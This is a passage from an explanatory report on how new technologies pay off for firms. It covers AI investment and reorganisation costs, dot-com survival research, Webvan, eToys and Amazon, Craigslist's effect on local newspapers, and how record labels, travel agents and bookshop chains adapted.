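The need to reorganise work could still delay returns. Peng finds that investment in AI hardware is growing faster than investment in computers did at the same stage, but that spending on redesigning work appears to be growing more slowly. Statistics may miss some of this spending. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* (2026) reports that companies usually book it as an ordinary cost, and that Goldman's economists thought in May that spending on reorganisation and software was about as large as spending on infrastructure, which was likely to reach $700 billion in 2026. A survey by the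 Atlanta Fed implies that spending on reorganisation and software is much lower, at about $280 billion. At the computer-era ratio, $700 billion of hardware would need about $1.2 trillion of other investment. The comparison is rough, because a few technology companies are building the data centres and their customers will do most of the reorganising, perhaps years later.

### When the productivity arrives, does the profit?

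The delay argument is about output per hour, and whether higher output per hour raises profit depends on competitors. Suppose the firm in the table can sell every job it finishes at $1,000. Its monthly profit falls from $20,000 to zero in the first year, then rises to $8,000 in the second and $28,000 in the third. By the end of the third year it has earned $288,000 less than if it had changed nothing. From then on it earns $50,000 a month and makes up the shortfall in under ten months.

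Suppose its rivals finish reorganising at the same time and every firm passes the whole labour saving on to customers. The price falls to about $815. If the firm still sells 100 jobs a month, it cuts its staff, earns $20,000 a month again and never recovers the $288,000. If the lower price raises its sales to 130 jobs a month, it earns $26,000 a month and needs four years to recover the money. Refusing would again be worse, leaving a profit of about $1,500 a month. But after three years of waiting, the firm is roughly back where it began, even though its productivity is 30 per cent higher.

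Total profits did rise in the computer era. Goldman Sachs' *What the booms in electricity and internet show about AI* finds that American company profits grew modestly faster than the economy from 1996 to 2005. Shares boomed and crashed during that period, so investors who bought at the top did badly even though productivity was growing quickly. The figures do not show which firms earned the extra profit.

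Delay also cannot explain every disappointing result. Hitt and Brynjolfsson found no sign that computers had raised large firms' profits, even though those firms were already producing more with them, so unfinished reorganisation does not obviously explain the lack of extra profit. Buffett's looms worked as promised from the start, so more time would have made no difference to Berkshire's mills.

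A better argument for optimism about profits is that rivals find a reorganised firm harder to copy than a computer. A company that spends five years learning to work differently may keep its lead for some time. This would fit the evidence, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that the gap in profit margins between the best and worst firms has widened in most industries. But methods spread too, sometimes with help from whoever sells the technology. In 1905 the utility Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because it wanted to sell them electricity. A factory could not easily keep a good use of motors to itself if the utility would design the same thing for a competitor.

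The firms that gain later may also not be the ones that struggled early. Utilities found it easier to sell unit drive to firms putting up new buildings than to those with their own generators. Some of the firms that built were established companies, such as Scovill, a manufacturer in Waterbury, Connecticut, which switched to unit drive mainly because the old shafts made it hard to expand. Others were small firms that had previously rented a room and a share of the power from someone else's shaft. Industry-wide statistics show the same rise in productivity whether established companies or small firms made the gains.

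A firm with heavy debts may also fail before the gains arrive. Global Crossing was right about how quickly traffic would grow, but it still went bankrupt. Even if a workplace survives, it may see the gains only under a new owner. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that European establishments got more out of their computers after American multinationals took them over, but not after takeovers by other foreign companies.

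## How many dot-com companies survived, and what did the survivors change?

Dot-coms, the companies that set out in the 1990s to do business over the internet, had no old factory or office to reorganise, so they could use the new technology from their first day. But they had to start earning money before their investors lost patience. Researchers who followed individual firms found that about half survived, although the figure depends heavily on which firms they followed and whether they counted a sale as survival. Most people guess that about 90 per cent failed, according to an informal survey in strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*.

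### Counting the survivors

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, began with 1,142 requests for money sent to one American venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies. The firms had all sought venture capital, but only 14 per cent ever received any, from this fund or another, and 59 per cent had no record of any outside investment. Some accounts of the study wrongly describe them as firms that had received venture capital. The economists kept the 788 firms that depended on the internet for revenue and had started offering something for sale on a website. They counted a firm as alive if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service in 2004.

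By that test 376 firms, or 48 per cent, survived. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006), a press release, calls this the five-year survival rate, but it covers firms of all ages. The paper's estimate for firms reaching the age of five is 53 per cent. Between 6 and 19 per cent of the firms closed in each year from 2000 to 2004, which is normal for a young industry:

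| Industry | Period | Average share of firms leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1900–09 | 15% |
| Cars | 1910–19 | 18% |
| Tyres | 1905–20 | 10% |
| Tyres | 1921 | 30% |
| Televisions | 1950–52 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–54 | 6% |
| Dot-coms | 2000–04 | 14% |

The comparison probably makes the dot-coms' survival rate look a little better than it was. The survivors include 57 firms that other companies had bought, whereas studies of factories usually count a purchase as an exit. Without them, the survival rate would be about 40 per cent. A firm also had to be still operating to send in its plan, which may help explain why so few closed in 2000.

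Companies that started later were less likely to survive. By the end of 2004, 35 per cent of the firms that had started by 1996 were gone, against 50 per cent of those that started in 1999 and 65 per cent of those that started in 2000. An early count by the research firm VentureOne, reported by Datamation, showed a similar pattern. Of 1,842 companies that first received venture capital in 1999, 22 per cent had already closed, against an average of 15 per cent for companies first funded between 1992 and 1998, even though the older companies had had more time to fail.

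Other researchers followed different groups of firms:

| Firms | Followed until | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 788 that had asked one fund for money | End of 2004 | 48% operating, some under a buyer |
| Nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses | Late 2004 | 55% active |
| 356 that listed on the Nasdaq exchange, 1998–2001 | March 2005 | About a third still listed |
| 130 that listed their shares, 1996–2005 | Mid-2006 | 32% independent, 48% merged or sold, 19% failed |
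| 7,000 to 10,000 with outside funding | Spring 2003 | At least 3,892 sold, 962 closed or bankrupt |

The marketplaces, where companies bought supplies from one another, come from the strategy+business article that Kirsch co-wrote. "Active" does not necessarily mean healthy, since the researchers who built an earlier database of 1,802 such marketplaces found it hard to tell long-term survivors from those barely surviving, according to strategy+business' *E-Marketplace Survival Strategies*. The 356 Nasdaq firms come from *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* (2006), where leaving the exchange can mean either failure or a merger.

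These figures differ mostly because of how they count companies that were sold. *Technological Innovation and Market Turbulence* (Wang, 2006) reports that nearly 5,000 dot-coms left the market in three years, but four fifths of them were sold. Some sellers got a good price, while others were getting rid of a business that was about to close. The totals do not separate the two. The share of dot-coms that succeeded was probably well below half, even though far fewer than 90 per cent shut down.

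### "Get Big Fast"

Many dot-coms lost money on purpose. Their founders and investors believed the first company to become large in an online market would keep that market, so they spent heavily on advertising, warehouses and low prices and expected to profit later. People called this strategy "Get Big Fast".

The idea has a sound basis in some markets. An auction site becomes more useful to sellers as more buyers join, and vice versa. Economists call this a network effect, and it makes the leader hard for a newcomer to displace. eBay had this advantage. A shop selling new toys or groceries mostly does not, because a customer gains little when other people shop there too.

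Goldfarb and colleagues explain the strategy's spread with a model of herding. Each venture capitalist researches a business and privately judges whether it suits a large investment, a small one or none. The others see the investment but don't learn for some time whether it worked. In the paper's worked example, five large investments in a row lead the sixth venture capitalist to invest heavily whatever its own research suggests. After that, new investments reveal nothing about anyone's research, so the herd can stay wrong for as long as the results are unknown.

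Online shops' poor results went unnoticed for a long time because people in the industry were not looking at profit. At Christmas 1998, journalists and analysts judged the shops by their visitors and revenue. Online sales doubled or tripled the next Christmas, but most of the shops still lost money, and investors could no longer blame the losses on early problems.

In the model, the venture capitalists then switch to smaller investments, but their investors learn of the failures later and cannot tell large investments from small ones, so they withdraw from both. This fits the fall in new commitments to internet venture funds, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

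Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that too few dot-coms entered the market. A large, well-funded pioneer may have put off people who would have started something smaller, and after the crash there was little money for anyone who had learned from the pioneers' mistakes. The researchers think more firms should each have received less money, and do not argue that the industry needed more in total.

The evidence that too few dot-com companies entered the market is thin. If entry was too low, the firms that did enter should have faced less competition and survived more often, and their survival rate was indeed respectable. But the economists acknowledge that this is their only empirical support, and a respectable survival rate can have many causes. George Day and Adam Fein take the opposite view of business marketplaces in Knowledge at Wharton's *Surviving the Shakeout*, blaming the trouble there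 on new companies that entered too fast without finding distinct niches. Both views could be right if too many firms crowded into the obvious markets and too few tried anything else.

The study also found no measurable link between funding and survival. Of the firms with no outside investment, 47 per cent survived, compared with 52 per cent of venture-backed firms. Among the 40 best-funded firms, 67 per cent survived, but many of these had started early, and early firms survived more often anyway. After allowing for this, the economists estimated that the best-funded firms were about a third less likely to close in a given year than unfunded ones, but with so few firms the difference could be chance.

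Among the 130 listed firms, those with more employees had a higher risk of bankruptcy right after listing, and this disadvantage disappeared after about three years. That would fit a strategy that made firms too large too soon. But only 25 of the firms failed, which is too few to estimate such a pattern reliably.

### Surviving without paying investors back

Goldfarb and colleagues looked separately at 138 firms that had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion. Half had closed, 17 had been sold or gone public, and 52 were still private. Across the closed, sold and public firms, investors lost 44.5 per cent a year, which would reduce a dollar to 31 cents in two years.

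Nobody could value the 52 private firms. If all of them eventually sold for as much as the average of the 17, the group would have returned 11.1 per cent a year, which the economists considered optimistic. To reach 27 per cent, a typical return for venture capital, the group would have needed one company that paid its investors $10 billion, on the scale of Amazon or eBay. About half of the group's firms were still operating, much like the rest of the sample, but they were mostly poor investments.

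Earlier investors did much better. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by Hendershott, who found that a dollar of venture capital put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all the gain came from a few companies that had received the money by 1997.

An online shop that supports a family is a success for its owner but can still disappoint its investors. A venture fund needs a few very large winners to cover its losses, so it may prefer to close the shop and recover what it can.

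### What struggling firms tried

When funding stopped, many dot-coms changed what they sold or whom they sold it to. Kauffman, Miller and Wang, in *When Internet Companies Morph*, collected press reports on 125 internet companies that changed strategy in 2000 and 2001. The most common change was to look for business customers. Of the 90 companies that had been selling to consumers, 42 began seeking business customers, which had larger budgets and could be reached without advertising to the whole public. Of the 35 that already sold to businesses, 12 began seeking larger business customers.

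Across the whole group, 17 companies widened their range and 17 narrowed it. Nine opened shops or other physical premises, and 11 moved into traditional media.

These findings show what firms tried, but not what worked. Kauffman and colleagues could study only companies that were still operating and had been covered by journalists, and their article appeared in 2002, before most of the outcomes were known. Equal numbers of companies expanded and retreated, which suggests that there was no agreed remedy.

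### Webvan and FreshDirect

Webvan, an online grocer founded in 1996, is the best-known failure of the Get Big Fast strategy. In the first half of 1999 it had revenue of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses across the United States, modelled on an unproven pilot in Oakland, California.

Each Webvan warehouse could sell as much as 18 ordinary supermarkets. The company finished three, which ran at 30 to 40 per cent of capacity, according to strategy+business. That was too little to cover their costs. Suppose a warehouse costs $20 million a year however many orders it handles, has room for a million orders, and earns $25 on each after paying for the food and delivery. At full capacity, the warehouse costs $20 an order, leaving a $5 profit. At 35 per cent, it costs $57 an order, and Webvan loses $32 on each one. Like the railways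 and fibre carriers, Webvan had built far ahead of demand, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

FreshDirect began delivering in New York the following year. It also prepared orders in a central warehouse, but it had only one, in Queens, close to millions of people. It focused on fresh food at lower cost and stayed in one region while it learned. By 2006 it had 250,000 customers and estimated sales of $150 million a year, and had recently become profitable.

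The contrast supports the case for starting small, though one pair of firms is not enough to prove it. New York is unusually dense, so a van there can make more deliveries in an hour than it could in most of the places where Webvan operated. FreshDirect could also learn from Webvan's failure. It expanded patiently but did not become a national company. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize bought control of it in 2021 and sold it to Getir, a Turkish delivery company, in 2023.

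### eToys and Toys "R" Us

The online toy shop eToys listed its shares in 1999, and for a time investors valued it more highly than Toys "R" Us, which had hundreds of stores. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, dismissed the established chains in Newsweek that November, saying, "We have first mover advantage." But eToys had to pay for warehouses and advertising that the chains already had, and its sales at Christmas 2000 were little more than half its forecast. It went bankrupt in early 2001.

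Toys "R" Us had done badly online too. At Christmas 1999 its website took orders it could not deliver in time, and the company was one of seven retailers that paid penalties to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case. In August 2000 it agreed to let Amazon run its online shop. Toys "R" Us chose and bought the toys, and Amazon handled the website, storage and delivery.

In Wang's model, a new firm like eToys can do well at first and then be squeezed out. When a new technology arrives, newcomers can enter cheaply because they don't need shops. Established firms try to add the technology to their existing business, with the same chance of success each year. If that chance is 30 per cent, 30 per cent of them are online after one year, 51 per cent after two and 66 per cent after three. Each success adds to total supply and lowers the price, until firms that only sell online can no longer earn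 enough to stay. Online sales keep growing throughout. Entering can still make sense for a newcomer that expects to leave, as long as the early years are profitable.

American figures fit the model. Retailers that also had stores or catalogues made half of online retail sales in 1999 and three quarters in 2003. Their main advantage was complementary assets, the things besides the technology that a firm needs to profit from it, such as a known name, suppliers and a place to return goods. Toys "R" Us fits the model less neatly, because it needed an online-only company to make its website work. It also survived only for a time, going bankrupt in 2017 and closing its American stores the next year.

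### Amazon

Amazon also tried to get big fast. It did not make a full-year profit until 2003, and at the end of 2005 its losses since its founding still exceeded its profits by $2 billion. It had some luck in borrowing about $670 million by selling bonds in February 2000, weeks before the market began to fall. Its shares fell from over $100 in late 1999 to under $6 in 2001, and anyone who bought at the top had to wait until 2009 to break even.

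Amazon began by selling books and then added music, toys and other goods. In 1999 it began letting other sellers use its site, first through auctions and then through fixed-price shops. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, later told shareholders that hardly anyone came to either. The third attempt, Marketplace, began in November 2000 and put other sellers' offers on the same page as Amazon's own, so a rival could take a sale from Amazon on Amazon's site.

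The change let Amazon earn money from the competition that was hurting other online shops, with less risk than selling its own stock. Suppose a toy sells for $20. If Amazon buys it for $18 and spends $1 on storing it and handling the order, it earns $1 and bears the loss if nobody wants the toy. If another seller offers the same toy and Amazon takes a 15 per cent commission, Amazon earns $3 before the cost of running the site, and the other seller bears that risk. If competition drives the price down to $18, Amazon loses $1 on selling its own toy, but its commission on the other seller's toy only falls to $2.70.

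Marketplace also had a network effect that most online shops lacked, since more sellers attracted more buyers and vice versa. According to Bezos's 2018 letter to shareholders, other sellers' share of the physical goods sold on Amazon rose from 3 per cent in 1999 to 58 per cent in 2018. Marketplace also led to the end of Amazon's partnership with Toys "R" Us, which had paid to be the site's only seller of many toys. Toys "R" Us sued in 2004 because Amazon was letting others sell them, and a court ended the agreement in 2006.

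Amazon's other large change was to rent out computing. Amazon Web Services began offering online storage in March 2006 and virtual servers, rented by the hour, that August. The popular story that Amazon was renting out extra computers it had bought for the Christmas rush would be an ideal example of a firm finding a new market for spare capacity, if it were true.

People who built the business reject the story. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, called it "a myth" on Quora in 2011, and wrote that customers would have used up the retail site's spare capacity within two months of the launch. Renting out spare machines would also have been impractical, because customers who rented them in spring would still have needed them in December, when Amazon wanted them back.

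Other insiders trace the idea to work on Amazon's own systems. Benjamin Black, then an engineer there, recalled that in 2003 he and his manager, Chris Pinkham, proposed standardising and automating the company's computing. Near the end of the proposal, they suggested that Amazon might sell virtual servers to others. Andy Jassy, who ran the cloud business from the start, has said that Amazon's software teams were each spending months building the same basic storage and computing tools, and that managers realised other companies must have the same problem.

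These accounts come from people who had reason to credit foresight rather than luck, and who wrote or spoke after the business had succeeded. They disagree about who had the idea, but agree that Amazon was selling something it had learned to do well, and that it had to buy new machines to do so. In 2024 the cloud business brought in about 17 per cent of Amazon's sales and 58 per cent of its operating profit.

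## How did established businesses respond when the internet undercut them?

Amazon and other websites took much of their business from older companies, many of which had made their money by controlling a route to customers. A local newspaper was the cheapest way to reach every household in a city, and a travel agent was the easiest way to buy an airline ticket. The internet let these companies reach any customer at almost no added cost, but their rivals could do the same.

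If a newspaper costs 50 cents to print and deliver, a publisher who wants 100,000 more readers has to spend another $50,000 a day, and a newcomer has to buy a press and vans first. Online, extra readers cost the publisher and every other website almost nothing, so advertisers have many more places to advertise and the price of reaching a reader falls. For the ten-person firm, this would be like getting the new tool on the same day as all its rivals and hundreds of firms new to the business.

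### Newspapers and Craigslist

*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) reports that American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from selling copies in 2000. Classified advertisements, the short notices for cars, flats and jobs, brought in 40 per cent of the advertising money, or about a third of all revenue. Advertising revenue had fallen to $26 billion by 2010, and by 2013 it was down to its 1950 level after inflation.

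Craigslist, a website for classified ads, began as an email list in San Francisco in 1995. It opened in nine more American markets in 2000, four in each of the next two years, 16 in 2003, 30 in 2004 and 55 in 2005. Nearly all its ads were free, and it charged only for job ads in some large cities and for brokers' flat listings in New York. In 2010 a judge hearing a lawsuit by eBay, which owned part of Craigslist, found that the company made no great effort to maximise its profits. Newspapers that charged for classified ads were therefore competing with a rival that gave most of them away and was content to earn far less than it could.

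Many other websites were taking newspapers' advertising in these years, including eBay, the jobs site Monster and later Google. They reached the whole country at once, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes at the time. Craigslist arrived city by city, so researchers could compare newspapers that already faced it with newspapers that did not.

Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, also compared newspapers that relied on classified ads with those that did not, because they expected Craigslist to harm the first group most. They counted a paper as reliant if it employed a classified-ads manager. Suppose that after Craigslist opens, a paper with such a manager cuts its rate from $100 to $70, and a paper without one cuts its rate from $100 to $90. The second paper's $10 cut may reflect the economy or the internet in general, so the method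 attributes only the remaining $20 of the first paper's cut to its reliance on classifieds.

Djourelova and colleagues used a similar design with more than 1,500 daily papers, nearly half of which never faced a local Craigslist site in the period. They found that Craigslist opened earlier in places with more people and better internet access. Once they controlled for both, its timing was unrelated to the local papers' circulation or staff numbers, so Craigslist does not seem to have chosen places where papers were already in trouble.

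The table gives both sets of results for newspapers that relied on classified ads. The 2000 to 2007 figures are from Seamans and Zhu's study, as reported in NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, and the others are from Djourelova and colleagues.

| Change after Craigslist arrived | 2000–2007 | 1995–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified-ad rates | –20.7% | – |
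| Rates for display ads, the larger ads beside articles | –3.1% | – |
| Subscription prices | +3.3% | No significant change |
| Circulation | –4.4% | About –4% (per head of population) |
| Management and newsroom jobs | – | –14% |
| Articles naming local members of Congress and candidates | – | About –30% |

### How the damage spread to readers

Craigslist carried no news, so it gave newspaper readers no direct reason to leave. But the price they paid had depended on advertising. Suppose a paper has 10,000 subscribers, each of whom pays $150 a year, costs $120 to serve and brings in $250 of advertising, leaving the paper $280. If it raised the price by $15, it would lose 600 subscribers. It would collect $141,000 more from those who stayed but lose $168,000 from those who left, so the increase would not be worth making. If advertising falls to $100 per subscriber, each lost subscriber costs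 the paper only $130. The same increase then loses it $78,000, which is less than the $141,000 it gains. Other advertisers then pay less because the paper has fewer readers.

That is Seamans and Zhu's explanation for the rise in subscription prices and the fall in display rates. The price rise is the least certain part, because Djourelova and colleagues did not find it. They studied more newspapers over more years, and they measured each newspaper's reliance on classifieds before Craigslist arrived, so its reaction to Craigslist could not affect which group it was in. Both studies estimated the loss of circulation at about 4 per cent.

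Djourelova and colleagues think readers left mainly because the newspapers got worse. After Craigslist arrived, the average paper cut about 6 per cent of the jobs listed in an industry yearbook, and papers that relied on classifieds cut 14 per cent. Those papers cut 23 per cent of their advertising managers and about 9 per cent of their senior editors. Their number of politics editors fell significantly, but their number of sports or entertainment editors did not. They printed as many pages as before, so the remaining staff had more to do.

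Local politics is expensive to cover because a paper has to use its own reporters, whereas it can buy stories about the president from news agencies. The size of the fall in coverage is uncertain. The 2021 version of the study finds a fall of about 30 per cent at papers that relied on classifieds, and no significant fall in mentions of national leaders. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, finds an average fall of 12 per cent in mentions of local congressional candidates and a similar fall for national politicians.

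To find out which readers left, the researchers used surveys from around 2000 to identify the kinds of people who read the news pages and the kinds who read the classifieds. In later surveys, newspaper reading fell among likely news readers. It did not fall more among likely classifieds readers, as it would have if people had simply stopped buying a paper for its ads. The surveys did not record what each person had read before, so this finding depends on how accurately the researchers predicted it. Readers who left did not measurably switch to national papers, television or news websites.

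The researchers also found that in areas where newspapers had relied on classifieds, voters became less likely to split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates for the House of Representatives did better. The published version, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Consumer surplus includes what people save on ads but not what their town loses when newspapers cover its politicians less.

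### How much of the money Craigslist took

Seamans and Zhu estimate that people who placed classified ads saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, in 2000 dollars. News reports such as *Craigslist costs US newspapers billions* (2013) described this as a $5 billion loss for newspapers. Newspapers may have lost a different amount, because someone who would never have paid for an ad gains from a free one without costing a newspaper anything. Seamans called the $5 billion figure conservative and said it would probably have been a lot higher if the study had run to 2012.

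Even so, $5 billion over eight years is about $600 million a year, or 3 per cent of what newspapers earned from classifieds in 2000. Their annual advertising revenue was $23 billion lower in 2010 than in 2000, so Craigslist's nickname of "newspaper killer" overstates its role. The research is good evidence of what happens to a paper that loses classified revenue, but most of the lost revenue either stayed with advertisers who found cheaper alternatives elsewhere or went to the websites that supplied them, above all Google and later Facebook.

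### Cutting costs or changing the paper

Most local papers cut staff, one of the four responses open to the ten-person firm. Some also tried to sell a different kind of paper. When advertising pays for nearly everything, two papers in the same city both do best by printing what most people want. Once readers pay more of the cost, each paper has a reason to offer something the other does not.

Seamans and Zhu (2017), in *Repositioning and Cost-Cutting*, measured how far newspapers moved away from their rivals by comparing the job titles of editors at 915 daily papers. A paper with a business editor, for example, counted as further from a rival that had a travel editor instead. After Craigslist arrived, the distance between a paper and its closest competitor grew by about 5 per cent, mostly in cities with a large mix of black and white residents, whose tastes in news differ on average. Papers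 elsewhere were more likely to save money by buying stories from news agencies and using outside agents to sell advertising. Editors' titles are a crude guide to what a paper prints, and Seamans and Zhu (2011), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, an early draft of their first study, found no change in content.

By 2014, 93 of the 428 newspapers that had faced Craigslist no longer published daily, but only 16 had closed. Papers that had changed their content or costs either the least or the most were more likely to give up daily publication than those in between, which makes it hard to draw advice from the result. Djourelova and colleagues also found that Craigslist's arrival did not reduce the number of papers in a county. Most newspapers survived, but with smaller staffs and fewer readers.

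### Schibsted's classified sites

A newspaper company could also start its own classified site and take business from its papers before anyone else did. Schibsted, the Norwegian publisher of the dailies *Aftenposten* and *VG*, did this in 2000, when it launched Finn with several regional newspapers. In 2003 it bought Blocket, the leading Swedish site, and then expanded into other countries, including France with Leboncoin.

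Schibsted had two advantages over a local American paper. It started before a free rival had gathered most of the buyers and sellers in its market, and it had national reach. Classified sites have strong network effects, as eBay's auctions did, and Finn could draw on newspapers that together covered Norway's main cities. A publisher in one American city could build a local site but had little chance of making it the place where the whole country looked for a car or a job.

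Several large American newspaper groups jointly owned the car site Cars.com. In 2014 Gannett, the publisher of *USA Today*, paid $1.8 billion for the part it did not already own. The following year Gannett split into two companies, one with the newspapers and the other with Cars.com and the television stations. The investment had been a success for shareholders, but it no longer paid for the newspapers' reporting.

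Schibsted eventually made a similar separation. In 2019 it floated most of its foreign sites as Adevinta, which private-equity firms bought in 2024 at a valuation of about 141 billion kroner, or $13 billion. Also in 2024, Schibsted sold its newspapers for 6.3 billion kroner to its largest shareholder, a foundation called the Tinius Trust. The trust may not have paid the market price because of its close ties to Schibsted, but that can't explain a difference of more than 130 billion kroner.

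The company that remains is called Vend and runs Finn, Blocket and other Nordic sites. Its revenue in 2024 was 6.4 billion kroner, according to Vend's *Interim report Q3 2025* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026 it was 1.7 billion kroner, or roughly $180 million, the same as a year earlier, according to Vend's *Interim report Q2 2026* (2026). Profits rose because the company cut costs. Some parts of the business are still growing, including property ads, where revenue rose 13 per cent in the first quarter, according to Online Marketplaces' *Vend Q1 2026* (2026).

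Schibsted therefore used the third response, moving into a new market, and its shareholders kept much of the gain. Its newspapers had a rich owner for more than twenty years, while most local American papers were cutting their newsrooms. Schibsted's former papers must now rely mainly on subscriptions and advertising, as other newspapers do, though their new owner is a foundation that does not need to maximise profit.

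### The New York Times

In 2005 the New York Times began charging for online access to its columnists through a subscription called TimesSelect. It ended the subscription two years later because it expected to earn more from advertising to a larger free audience. Advertising then fell sharply in the financial crisis, and in January 2009 the company borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at an interest rate of 14 per cent.

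In March 2011 The New York Times began charging people who read more than a set number of articles a month on its website. Within a year, revenue from readers exceeded revenue from advertising. The company later added subscriptions to recipes and puzzles, and in 2022 it bought the word game Wordle and the sports site The Athletic. In 2024 its revenue was $2.6 billion, of which subscriptions brought in $1.8 billion and advertising $0.5 billion. By the autumn of 2025 it had more than 12 million subscribers, only a small minority of whom took the printed paper.

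The Times's main advantage over local papers was that people would pay for it wherever they lived. Reporting costs the same however many people read it. A newsroom that costs $300 million a year costs $30 for each of 10 million subscribers. A local newsroom that costs $6 million a year needs $200 from each of 30,000 subscribers, and few people outside the city want its news at any price. Almost free distribution therefore helped the Times a great deal and a paper in Ohio very little, although both got it at the same time.

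The Times mostly used the second response, selling more of the same service, and also used the fourth, leaving other businesses. In 2013 it sold *The Boston Globe* for $70 million, twenty years after buying it for $1.1 billion. It had already sold its television stations and regional papers. Adjusted for inflation, the company is less than half the size it was in 2000, when its revenue was about $3.5 billion, or more than $6 billion in 2024 dollars. Growing subscription revenue has made it profitable again but has not replaced everything it lost or sold.

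Research on Craigslist found that, up to 2010, people who stopped reading local papers did not turn to national ones in measurable numbers. It therefore does not support the idea that the Times took local papers' readers, although the Times can now sell to all of them. The data end just before the Times began to charge, so they don't show what happened once it started competing hard for subscribers across the country.

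### Recorded music

For record companies, the internet removed the cost of copying as well as the cost of delivery. Napster, a program that let people download songs from one another's computers for free, appeared in June 1999. Sales of recorded music in the United States peaked that year at $14.6 billion, nearly all of it from CDs, according to the Recording Industry Association of America. By 2014 they had fallen to about $6.7 billion, a drop of two thirds after adjusting for inflation.

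Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in music sales was due to file sharing. Sales in the 1990s had been unusually high because people were replacing their records and cassettes with CDs, and that could not last. Legal downloads also hurt revenue. A listener who wanted two songs from a $15 album had to buy the whole album in 1999, but could buy just those songs for $2 after Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003.

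The record companies first went to court. They had Napster shut down in 2001 and then sued thousands of people who shared files, but new services replaced the ones they closed. They also cut staff and merged, which reduced the five major companies to three, Universal, Sony and Warner. Revenue recovered only after they licensed their music to streaming services such as Spotify, which launched in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. Subscribers could play almost any song for about $10 a month, which was easier than downloading it illegally.

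American recorded-music revenue was $17.7 billion in 2024, and 84 per cent of it came from streaming. That was a record before adjusting for inflation, but it was still more than a third below the 1999 peak, which is worth about $27.5 billion in 2024 dollars. Because the population had grown, spending per person fell even more, from about $99 to $52 in 2024 dollars, although the typical subscriber can hear far more music than anyone owned in 1999.

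Copyright saved the record companies, and local newspapers had no comparable protection. Only one company can license a particular recording, whereas anyone can carry an ad for a used car. A streaming service without the songs of one of the three big record companies would be hard to sell, so those companies could demand a large share of the revenue. Spotify pays about two thirds of its revenue to the owners of music, and it did not make a full-year profit until 2024. The record companies ended up selling the same product in a new way, for a smaller total shared among fewer firms. Listeners gained most. Record shops lost nearly everything, and Tower Records, one of the largest American chains, closed its shops in 2006.

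### Travel agents

American travel agents used to earn most of their income from airlines, which paid them 10 per cent of the price of each ticket. In 1995 Delta capped the payment at $50 for a domestic return ticket, and other large airlines followed. They lowered the rate to 8 per cent in 1997 and 5 per cent in 1999, by which time the commission on a $600 ticket had fallen from $60 to $30. In 2002 they stopped paying a standard commission.

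The internet made the later cuts possible, although the first came before many people booked flights online. An airline that stopped paying agents in 1990 would have lost most of its sales, because agents would have sent customers to its rivals. By 2002 customers could buy from the airline's own website or from online agencies such as Expedia, which Microsoft had launched in 1996. The attacks of September 2001 and a recession had also made airlines desperate to save money.

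The number of travel agents in the United States fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to well under 80,000 by 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those who remained began charging customers fees and moved towards work that websites do badly or that still paid commission, such as cruises, group tours, complicated foreign trips and business travel. The agents who stayed were following the third response, and a large share of the rest the fourth.

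Airlines kept the money they had once paid in commission, but competition probably made them pass much of it on to passengers. Online agencies did their best business with hotels, which are numerous and often little known, and so need far more help finding customers than large airlines do. Commission remained part of the travel business, but hotels were now paying it to a few very large websites. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, had revenue of $23.7 billion in 2024, most of it from accommodation.

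### Borders and Barnes & Noble

Borders and Barnes & Noble were the two largest American bookshop chains in the 1990s, and they sold similar books in similar shops. Barnes & Noble opened its own online shop in 1997. Borders handed its website over to Amazon in 2001, as Toys "R" Us had done with its toys the year before, and did not take it back until 2008. By then Amazon had seven more years of experience and had introduced the Kindle, its electronic reader. Borders also relied more than Barnes & Noble on CDs and DVDs, which were losing customers to the internet too. It went bankrupt in February 2011 and closed its last 399 shops that year, eliminating about 10,700 jobs.

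Barnes & Noble outlasted Borders even though its online efforts mostly lost money. Its website never came close to Amazon's. Its e-reader, the Nook, launched in 2009, sold well for a few years and then lost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2019 the investment firm Elliott bought the company for $683 million, including its debts, a poor result for anyone who had held the shares through the decade. Barnes & Noble had the advantage of carrying less debt than Borders when sales fell, and for a time it gained customers in towns where Borders had closed.

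Barnes & Noble recovered by selling the same product better. Under Elliott's ownership, its new chief executive, James Daunt, let the staff of each shop choose their own books and stopped taking publishers' money to display particular titles. Amazon and its customers kept most of what the chains had lost, since books had become cheaper and Amazon sold far more of them than anyone else. But enough people still wanted to browse in shops for the chain to grow again. In 2024 it opened more than 50 shops, more than it had opened in the ten years to 2019.

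## Did firms survive by adapting, or were they replaced?

The history of American bookshops in the internet era can support either adaptation or replacement. Barnes & Noble is still in business, and its decision to let each shop pick its own stock looks like adaptation. But Borders closed and Amazon grew, which is replacement.

Most research on organisations emphasised adaptation until 1977, when the sociologists Hannan and Freeman proposed models of competition and selection instead in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They argued that firms are slow to change because they have money sunk in plant, staff trained for particular jobs, and departments that would lose power in a reorganisation. They later added that customers and lenders prefer a firm that does the same thing reliably, so the routines that help a firm succeed also make it hard to change. In this theory, as the course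 text *Organizational Ecology* explains, such inertia goes with good performance, and a firm that tries to remake itself may be more likely to close.

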